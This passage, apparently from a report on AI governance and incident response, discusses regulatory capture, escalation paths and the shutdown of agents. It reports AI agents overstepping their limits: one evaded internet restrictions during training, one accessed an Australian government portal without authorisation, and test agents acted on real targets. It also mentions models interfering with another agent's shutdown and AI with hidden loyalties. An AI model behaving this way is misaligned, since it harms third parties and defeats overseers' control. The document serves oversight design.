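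The most debated example is a change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause the development of more capable models if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

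Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing the pledge. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped would bind everybody, and that a single company couldn't meet some of the strictest security requirements without a government's help. In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish safety plans and report regularly on risk.

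These are serious arguments, and a pause by one company might have achieved little. They also all became more convenient as keeping the pledge became more expensive. The old version tied a pause to missing safeguards, while the new one depends partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead. That is a weak tripwire, because Anthropic decides whether the condition has been met and would lose money by acting on it. The statement that Hendrycks promoted accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is the wrong word, because Anthropic announced the change, and critics could respond to it only because it was public.

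A company that wants to keep its promises under commercial pressure could make them harder to weaken than to strengthen. For instance, a weaker version might take effect only after 90 days and with the approval of trustees who own no shares. The delay could keep a bad rule in force for longer, but it would give staff and outsiders time to object.

The company behind the example assistant can apply the lessons of Gujarat to its own reviewers. It should pay them without regard to launch dates, assign them to features at random, and let somebody outside the product team choose their tests. The pre-mortem's tripwire, 15 approvals in a row, gives only moderate evidence of capture. Using the earlier figures, an independent reviewer who rejects 16% of features would trigger it about 7% of the time (0.84^15), while a captured reviewer who rejects 2% would trigger it about 74% of the time (0.98^15).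 A captured reviewer could also easily avoid the alarm by rejecting something trivial.

Rechecking is harder to evade. An outside team that catches 80% of faults and re-examines 50 approved features would expect to find about two faults if the independent reviewer had approved them, and about seven if the captured one had. The company must choose the 50 at random, and the outside team must not depend on the head of product for its next contract.

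Oversight could also fail if a few people control the AI system itself. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the many soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation coups have always needed. The group might have AI workers that obey only its leaders, systems with hidden loyalties, or exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. An honest reviewer would be little help if the system had been trained to conceal whom it served. Their proposed defences include audits for secret loyalties, rules against AI systems that serve one person's interests, and access for several independent institutions. The scenario remains hypothetical, but it gives companies a reason to ensure that no single executive can secretly change a model's instructions.

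### A pre-mortem on the planned standards body

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned a standards body without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had already confirmed the talks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In mid-October, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) still described the companies as building it. No confirmed report of a launch had appeared by late November.

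SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its founders have not settled who must join or whether it will run tests itself. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that its enforcement powers are undefined.

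The founders modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers and which its members pay for. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. The SEC, a public regulator, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. As Austin points out, SAFA has no such regulator above it. The SEC can also fail, as it did when it missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud despite repeated warnings, but it gives a broker's victims, competitors and employees somewhere else to complain if FINRA protects its members.

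A pre-mortem could help the founders before they settle the rules. It needs two announcements, because SAFA could fail by being too lenient or by keeping competitors out:

- "It is December 2029. A member's model has helped to kill hundreds of people. An auditor we accredited passed it three weeks earlier, and the member had followed every one of our standards."
- "It is December 2029. Serious incidents are as common as ever. Hospitals and banks buy only certified models, and five small developers have closed because they couldn't get a certificate."

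A session might produce the reasons below. The tripwires are invented.

| Reason for failure | Countermeasure | Tripwire |
|---|---|---|
| Members chose and paid their auditors | A common fund, random assignment and rechecks | Rechecks contradict one passed test in ten |
| Members ignored inconvenient standards | Penalties fixed in a contract before the first audit | A member releases a model before its audit ends |
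| Staff hoped to work for a member | A paid cooling-off year | Two senior staff join members within a year of leaving |
| The founders defined which models needed a certificate, and what it cost | Votes for small and open-weight developers, and fees based on revenue | The certificate costs any applicant more than 1% of its revenue |

李 reports that some people in the industry already fear the last problem, especially for open-weight developers. Meta and many of those developers are not expected to face the first evaluations. This would spare them the cost but could leave them without a say in the standards. Competition law offers some protection. The lawyer Huijts argues that European law may allow developers to agree on safety standards, provided the standards don't make it harder for others to enter or expand in the market.

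The table has no column for owners because the plan provides no suitable ones. If SAFA's chief executive owned every tripwire, the founders could dismiss the person who raised the alarm. At least one owner should work for a public body with the right to see SAFA's records. The White House shares the blame for this gap with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because the companies had asked for federal oversight and were told to agree among themselves first.

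The voluntary *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which President Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September 2026, does little to fill this gap. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

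Austin also describes the uncomfortable position of Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Ferguson attended the signing, revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several of the signatories, and soon joined the task force that manages the government's relations with them. An official at the agency said that America had to win the AI race. An overseer who wants the companies to move fast may be lenient without any pressure from them. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, such leniency isn't capture unless the industry caused it, but it could let a dangerous model through just as capture could.

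California has gone further by legislating. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two acts signed that autumn. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems. The state has until January 2028 to set up the process for designating these organisations.

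An abandoned draft of SB 813 shows how an audit law can invite capture. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), in any lawsuit over injury or damage, the court would have started by presuming that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care. This would have made certificates very valuable and given developers good reason to hire the most lenient certifier. The final law has no such presumption.

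On its own, the register resembles Gujarat's old system, in which licensed auditors still depended on the plants that hired them. A METR employee acknowledges "soft pressure" to keep developers willing to work with auditors in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November 2026 California published recommendations to make audits compulsory, let the state revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence, and consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Auditors would also have to give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

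Those proposals come closer to the Gujarat experiment than anything else American officials have put forward for AI. They were not yet law in late November, when Governor Newsom asked legislators to pass them within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The published summaries don't mention random assignment or rechecks, and an official who assigns auditors by hand could become a target for lobbying.

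### Too weak, too costly, or both

Critics accuse AI companies of writing rules too weak to restrain them, and also of seeking rules so expensive that smaller rivals can't comply. Both accusations can be true of the same rule. A $5 million annual audit takes 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion a year, and half at one that earns $10 million. If the audit is also superficial, it excludes the small company without making the large one safer.

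There is a commercial motive for the second kind of rule. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with the leading closed American models to just over four months. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the outlet that many companies hold their views on safety sincerely but are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. A company's sincerity doesn't make the rules it supports any better or worse.

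A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress shows how to judge such proposals clause by clause. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind it would cover a developer of very large models only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Small rivals would be exempt, which is strong evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to burden them with paperwork. The bill would also subject Anthropic to regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have to report certain imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours.

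Other clauses would protect large developers. The bill would override some state laws on audits and incident reports. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. An assistant that slowly damaged thousands of families would never meet that condition. Only the Department of Commerce could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. These clauses may still be defensible, because a power to stop products needs limits and developers have good reasons to want one national rule instead of fifty.

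Opponents of regulation use the same danger to argue for waiting. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose the public to regulatory capture, which is more likely where technology changes quickly and companies know much more than regulators do. This is a good reason to design a regulator carefully, but it isn't enough to decide whether to have one. A company that regulates itself has the same advantages in knowledge and money, and no outsider has the power to overrule it. Someone who opposes a rule because it might be captured would need to argue that the capture would be strong enough to leave the public worse off than with no rule.

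It is too early to call Anthropic's draft a case of capture. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and the text contains clauses that suit it. But Carpenter and Moss would also require that policy had actually moved away from the public interest, and Congress has not passed the bill. If it does, the new law should be compared with the state laws it replaces, starting with whether a developer can still choose its own auditor.

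## Who decides when something goes wrong, and how fast

An honest reviewer can find a fault in time and still not prevent the harm, because reviewers often have no authority to stop the product. An escalation path addresses this with six parts: a tripwire, a severity level, a named decision-maker with a deputy, a time limit, a default action if nobody answers, and a rule about which outsiders to tell.

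### What to settle in advance

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adapts the methods security teams use against hackers to companies that run AI models. It divides the work into four stages. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets tripwires and writes down who may decide what. In monitoring, staff watch the model in use and separate real incidents from false alarms. In execution, they judge how severe the incident is, restrict the model and warn the people affected. In recovery, they repair the model, test it and revise the plan. The speed of execution depends mostly on preparation, because having to settle who has authority once an emergency has begun would delay the response.

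One of their example tripwires is clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The response begins with an emergency meeting, followed by a decision to limit the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older version. A meeting can go on for hours, so it would be safer to restrict the model first and meet afterwards.

The severity level determines how drastic the response should be. O'Brien and colleagues list several measures short of shutdown, such as blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, turning off a feature or banning a risky use. These make it easier to act early because the decision-maker doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and breaking every product built on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days,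 but few businesses depended on either.

The plan should name a deputy as well as a decision-maker, but even two people may not be enough. Suppose each answers 80% of urgent calls in time. If their absences are unrelated, both will miss 4% of calls, or two in fifty. If they are on the same flight, the deputy can't provide backup. The default action applies whenever neither answers in time.

A company can also let more people stop the system. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's "Andon cord", which lets any worker on a production line trigger a pause. Amazon gives its customer support staff a similar power over products that buyers report as defective. This saves time but causes more mistaken stops. Under the framework, restrictions should therefore be designed to happen when the company needs them and not otherwise.

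The time limit for a decision should depend on how fast the harm grows. If criminals are sending 600 fraudulent emails a minute through the example assistant, they will have sent 18,000 after 30 minutes and 90,000 after two and a half hours. Some harms are complete within seconds. Once a user has received instructions for making a pathogen, blocking the account doesn't remove them from the user's possession, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend an automatic filter for such cases. They also want people to be able to act when no tripwire has been triggered, since no list of tripwires will be complete.

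### The tripwires developers already have

The best-known tripwires in AI are capability thresholds, such as Google's critical capability level for manipulation. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". These thresholds define what a company must do before it develops a model further or releases it, but they are much less useful to an engineer who sees a strange alert outside working hours.

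*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear and detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic had promised to develop procedures for such incidents but gave no further details. The companies have changed their rules since then. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

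OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A committee suits these decisions because the model does not move to the next stage until the committee has finished. An agent that is already misbehaving would continue while a committee deliberated, so responding to it requires a procedure with fewer people and a deadline.

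### A ladder for the example assistant

The company behind the example assistant could use three levels for its email tool. The first two tripwires come from its earlier plans, and all the figures are invented.

| | Level 1: contained | Level 2: spreading | Level 3: out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire | Ten accounts less than a week old each send more than 200 emails in one day | Fifty complaints about fake bank emails in one day | The assistant sends emails that no user asked for from more than 20 accounts |
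| Who decides | Engineer on call | Head of security | Engineer on call, without asking anyone |
| Deputy | Second engineer on call | Security manager on duty | Any other engineer on duty |
| Time limit | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| If nobody answers | Those accounts lose the email tool | All accounts less than a month old lose it | Email and code tools go off for everyone |
| Who hears about it | The account holders | Banks and affected users, the same day | The chief executive at once, and the authorities within 24 hours |

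Companies tend to send more serious problems to more senior people, who are harder to reach and have more to consider. At Level 3 of this ladder, the most junior person in the chain can instead switch everything off. The chief executive learns of the decision but can't delay it. Somebody senior decides separately whether to turn the tools back on.

The head of the email tool doesn't appear in the table, although he owns the fraud tripwire. He is responsible for fixing the weakness, but he would probably be slow to pause a product whose success determines his bonus.

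Level 3 also hurts honest customers. A clinic that sends appointment reminders through the assistant would lose that service without warning. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on a fallback with such customers beforehand and include the right to restrict the model in their contracts. For the clinic, the fallback might be a list of phone numbers and someone to call them.

Manipulation and governance capture need the same six parts, with longer deadlines. If the live assistant reaches the tripwire in the test with paired family quarrels, the head of model training could have five working days to find the cause, after which the previous version returns by default. If a recheck suggests that the safety reviewers have become too lenient, the warning should go straight to the chair of the board's audit committee, because the reviewers' own manager might not pass it on.

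### Two and a half hours in September

On Sunday 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent in an environment with no access to the live internet. The agent had to find out who had written a blog post. When its searches failed, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, got an answer, and sent 18 more questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

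Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's incident report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first reply from outside |
| 10:02 | OpenAI's monitoring system raises its highest alert |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert |
| 12:34 | Somebody stops the run by hand |

The alert should have stopped the run automatically, but it didn't. There was also a failure of authority. For nearly two and a half hours, at least one person knew about the alert, yet nobody ended the run. OpenAI admits in its report that the missing automatic stop led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. An employee who expects dangerous runs to be stopped automatically may conclude that a run that continues isn't dangerous.

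The automatic stop and the human backup need separate repairs. A working automatic stop would have ended the run at about 10:02. Even with the stop broken, the run would have ended by 10:07 if a rule had required the reviewer to end any run still going five minutes after a top-level alert. That is 17 minutes after the first reply instead of 164. The rule is worth having even if the automatic stop now works, because it protects against the next mechanical fault. In September the human backup failed partly because the automatic stop had failed, so the two were not independent.

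OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The second assumption held in this instance, but detection doesn't prevent harm until someone acts on it. A safety case that relies on monitoring should therefore state how long the response may take and include evidence from timed tests.

A later review found that the monitoring was also less reliable than it first appeared. Other agents had reached outside services in a similar way, and the system had not rated all of these cases as severely as expected, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. In some cases, OpenAI's process for interpreting alerts had taken an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it never got out. Severity should depend on which barrier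 the agent crossed, regardless of what it found.

The incident did little harm, and OpenAI rated it much less serious than its earlier ones. It was still a poor result because it came two months after the Hugging Face breach. Gizmodo interpreted OpenAI's report on that breach as including plans for faster internal escalation and shutdown. After September, OpenAI paused tool-using work on its most capable models and began revising its response procedures.

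### False alarms and tired reviewers

Stopping the system at every alert would sometimes interrupt it needlessly. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guidance for customers, says that a flag means an agent's actions need review, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. O'Brien and colleagues add a third category, the "benign positive", which is an accurate alert about approved activity, such as a planned security test. Staff must apply this label carefully, because the alert that OpenAI's on-call staff let pass before the Hugging Face breach also came from a planned test.

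Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose the example assistant uses its tools in a million sessions a day and does something seriously wrong in ten of them. The monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 sessions. Reviewers receive about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real. At ten minutes each, reading them all takes about 168 hours, or an eight-hour day for 21 people.

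If the company can read only 200 alerts, chosen at random, its reviewers will find about two of the nine real ones. They may find fewer because of alert fatigue, the tendency of people who have dismissed a hundred alerts in a row to dismiss the next one without reading it properly.

Now suppose a second automatic check passes on 80% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones. About seven real alerts and 20 false ones remain, and one person can read them in four and a half hours. The second check misses two real incidents, but the company catches seven a day instead of two. The company could also automatically suspend all 27 sessions until they are reviewed, which would inconvenience 20 innocent users out of a million.

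Stopping the whole email tool is more expensive, so the right threshold depends on the costs. If an hour without the tool costs the company $100,000 and an hour of a real takeover does $5 million of damage, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2% (100,000 ÷ 5,000,000). People find this hard to accept in the moment because most stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. Managers who see ten mistaken stops in a row may well raise the threshold or scold the engineer. The company should therefore agree on the calculation beforehand and judge each decision by what the engineer knew at the time. In the September case, a mistaken stop would have lost OpenAI some training time, a small loss compared with letting an agent roam the internet.

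### Telling people outside

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened some private files as well as public ones. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian officials said the agent had not seen anyone's personal data and that the portal doesn't handle medical records or individual payments.

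The 84-day delay had two parts. OpenAI didn't know about the incident for the first 54 days, then knew for 30 days before the Australian government did. Better monitoring could have shortened the first part. The second depended on how quickly OpenAI escalated the incident. Reporting laws mainly address this second part, because their deadlines usually start when a developer learns of an incident.

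| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident covered by the act | 72 hours |
| The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
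| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European code is voluntary, but it spells out a legal duty under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Counted from 11 August, the deadlines would have been 14 August in New York, 16 August under the European rule for a serious breach and 26 August under California's ordinary rule. OpenAI took longer than all three allow, but it probably broke none of these rules. New York's act was not yet in force, and California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An agent that opens a foreign government's files without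 hurting anyone may fall outside that definition. A shorter deadline wouldn't help in such cases unless legislators also widened the definition.

A developer has some reason to wait before warning a government, because it needs to confirm what happened and because a government that receives many unconfirmed warnings may stop reading them. But the developer can send a short first notice and mark it as provisional. With such a notice, Australia could have checked its own logs in August while OpenAI continued its inquiry.

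After another OpenAI agent hijacked a German wiki forum, TechRadar reported OpenAI's argument that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training, testing and use. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has since released six incident reports, on 17 September, under a new disclosure framework, the first of their kind. OpenAI has also notified dozens of organisations whose systems its agents affected, and expects its review to take months. Public reports help other developers learn, but when an agent has entered someone's system, the owner needs a private warning first.

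American legislators disagree about whether outsiders should make these decisions or only be told about them. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) compares two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked the second bill in September. A federal official would not have been faster than OpenAI's reviewer, who saw the alert within three minutes. Outside authority is more useful when a company has known about a danger for days and prefers to continue.

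### Staff who disagree

Sometimes the decision-maker acts in time but makes the wrong choice. OpenAI's testers had reservations about the flattering update of April 2025, but the company released it anyway. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about advanced AI by itself. He asked Congress to protect whistleblowers, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*.

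California has since protected some of them. If employees who work on the risk of critical incidents report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the state's 2025 act forbids developers to punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to their directors at least every quarter.

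The act has gaps that matter for the example assistant. Its definition of a catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so a designer who believes the assistant is slowly separating users from their families isn't reporting one. Anonymity also offers little protection when only four people saw the alert, and monthly updates come too late to help in an incident that lasts an afternoon.

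The company therefore needs a fast channel as well. It could let any two people on call force a one-hour stop against the decision-maker's wishes, and report each dispute to the chair of the audit committee the next day. Requiring two people guards against one anxious or resentful employee. Staff will use this power only if they have seen someone use it mistakenly and keep their job, so the company should say in writing that an honest error will not count against anyone's pay or promotion.

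### Rehearsing the decision

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have been privately holding tabletop exercises, in which decision-makers talk through an invented crisis, according to an October 2026 Axios article reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It could begin with agents escaping from a test or a criminal using a public model. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

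OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which it said "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* notes that many large businesses plan for emergencies this way, so the exercises alone don't prove that the companies expect to cause a disaster.

Axios reports that AI companies' planning exercises focus mainly on educating members of Congress. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain ground in the November elections and move quickly to shut down AI, but would run into open-weight models that nobody can recall and a fragile economy that depends on AI investment. Executives believed that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, and they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. At that point, legislators will need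 technical help and will be most dependent on the companies that caused the problem, which is a good reason for public bodies to run their own exercises.

A company that has practised the congressional hearing may still be unprepared for the first hour of an incident, when OpenAI lost time in September. For the example assistant, the leader of an exercise could announce that it is 11 p.m. on a Saturday, fifty people have complained about fake bank emails, and the head of security isn't answering. Before anyone speaks, each person writes down who can now switch off the email tool. If six people write four different names, the company has already found a fault. The leader can then add complications, such as a call from the head of product saying that a large customer is in the middle of a launch, or a dashboard showing that the automatic stop has triggered while emails are still going out.

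There is little evidence that such exercises improve the response to a real AI incident. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff on likely and severe scenarios but don't report testing this. They cite Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who credited preparation with reducing red tape when the company had to repair its Bing chatbot after complaints from users. Scott was describing his own company, however, and he was referring to preparation in general rather than these exercises. Research on pre-mortems also gives some reason for caution, since the game developers who listed their likely failures mostly didn't change their plans.

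A company could easily collect better evidence. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from its research systems, which tests the barriers. It could also use some of these attempts to test its staff. It would disable the automatic stop, let a harmless attempt raise a real alert at a time the staff on duty don't know in advance, and measure how long they take to end the run. Repeating this every month, before and after a tabletop exercise, would show whether the exercise had made them faster.

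## Shutdown and restart

An AI agent is usually harder to stop than a program that runs on one machine and interacts with nothing else. An agent is a model joined to a second program, often called a harness, that connects it to files, accounts and tools. The model and harness usually run on different companies' computers, and the agent may have passed work to other agents, or to services that neither company controls.

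### What a stop has to reach

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Stopping the agent at any one of them is only a partial halt. If the provider stops the model, the harness can still carry out instructions it already has. If someone shuts down the harness's server, the program can restart elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy logs that investigators need. The Hugging Face breach added a seventh, the shared software service through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages.

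Suppose attackers take over a user's account on the example assistant and tell the assistant to send 1,000 fake bank emails. An engineer presses stop, and her dashboard shows "cancelled". The assistant's own session has stopped, but a lot may still be running elsewhere.

| What the stop must reach | What may still be happening | What the engineer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model process | Nothing, because the session has ended | Confirm that the model produces no more text for this account |
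| Delegated agents | Two helper agents that the assistant started are collecting more addresses | End every agent the session started, and any that those agents started |
| Credentials | A key to the mail service remains valid for another hour | Revoke the key, then try to use it |
| Network access | A program the assistant wrote is running on a rented server | Block its connections and save its logs |
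| Queued actions | 250 emails are waiting to go, and 150 more have a send time of 8 a.m. tomorrow | Freeze both lists |
| Work handed to other systems | 600 emails have arrived, and a victim's bank is processing a payment | Call the bank and warn the recipients |

No switch covers the case in the last row of the table. As Gulf News points out, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, so staff have to find out whether the payment is pending or complete and whether they can still stop it.

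The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to deal with such leftovers in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a cybersecurity test had taken action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, but an agent had left material on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove it. One agent had also posted instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used, so ending its run would not have stopped it from affecting the others.

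The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and disconnect agents from the computers running their models. Those measures would deal with the helper agents and the rented server in the table, but would not recall 250 emails already waiting at an outside mail service.

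Some of the NCSC's other advice makes it easier to stop an agent. Each agent should have its own identity, so that staff can withdraw its access without locking out a person. Credentials should be short-lived, so that any key the engineer overlooks soon expires. Organisations should protect logs against alteration, because the engineer will need them to find everything the assistant started.

Companies build important services to survive breakdowns, which can also make them harder to shut down. A-Team Insight notes that if a data centre goes offline, traffic may move to another region, backup systems may start and queued tasks may still run. The design that keeps the example assistant available during a power cut could also keep it sending emails after somebody unplugs a server.

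The less access an agent has, the fewer entries in the table apply to it. For example, an assistant that drafts emails but leaves the sending to the user has no queue of outgoing emails to freeze. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance from several agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

### Stopping less than everything

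Turning a system off can itself do damage. Perez compares AI agents with chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut things down in a set order. The company behind the example assistant has four main options, and each can hurt people who depend on the service.

A full stop turns off the whole assistant. It is the safest response to a fault that nobody understands, but a widower who talks to the assistant every evening would find it gone without warning. Reduced service turns off only the dangerous part, such as the email tool. Someone who then asks the assistant to cancel a carer's visit may assume it has done so, unless it clearly tells them that it can't send email.

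Quarantine cuts off one account or agent and preserves its memory, files and logs for investigators. It can also lock an innocent owner out of her own records if someone stole her password and misused the account. Rollback replaces the current version of a system with an earlier one, as OpenAI did after an April 2025 update made its model flatter users. Rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and it brings back any weakness the newer one had fixed.

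A company that can only shut a model down completely will have to do that even when a smaller measure would be enough. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and couldn't sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

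Even a narrow stop can go wrong. A California bill called the PAUSE Act would have made companion chatbots stop replying to a user after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote. If the moderators were busy, a suicidal user would have received no reply while waiting. The bill did not become law. Twelve states, including California, have passed laws requiring companion chatbot operators to refer such users to crisis services, but none of these laws requires operators to end the conversation.

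### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends that agents pass a stand-down drill before an organisation gives them access to its systems. In the drill, someone tells the agents to stop, and the organisation checks that they have lost their access and are no longer doing anything. The agents must be working as a team during the drill, because tests of single agents can miss what agents do together.

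An agent's own assurance that it has stopped should count for nothing, and neither should the dashboard. For the example assistant, the company could set twenty agents to work on a shared task that involves sending 100 emails to mailboxes it owns. Some of the emails would go out at once, some would wait in a queue, and a few would have a send time the next morning. Somebody then orders a stop at a moment the staff on duty don't know in advance. The company passes only if all of these are true:

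- After five minutes, no more emails arrive in the mailboxes.
- The mail service refuses every key the agents held when staff try to use it.
- Network records show no further connections from the agents or from anything they started.
- Staff can account for all 100 emails as sent, frozen or deleted.
- Nothing starts again during the next 24 hours.

The last condition is meant to catch scheduled jobs, because a shutdown that misses them looks successful until they run the next morning. The shutdown should count as failed if even one helper agent survives, since it might restart the others.

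Passing the drill once proves little. After 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, and it takes about 60 to bring that upper limit down to 5%. The company also has to repeat the drill whenever it adds a tool, because each tool gives work another way to leave the system.

Controlled studies in 2026 found that AI models sometimes interfered with the shutdown of another agent. A shutdown should therefore act on things the agents can't change, such as keys held by another service. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells a product that works this way. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the shutdown holds even if the agent tries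 to evade it, and a customer could test that claim with a drill.

### Who could have stopped it

Someone must also have the authority to order a stop and be willing to use it. Under a rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026, staff who receive one of its most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The following month, an OpenAI training run continued for about two and a half hours after such an alert.

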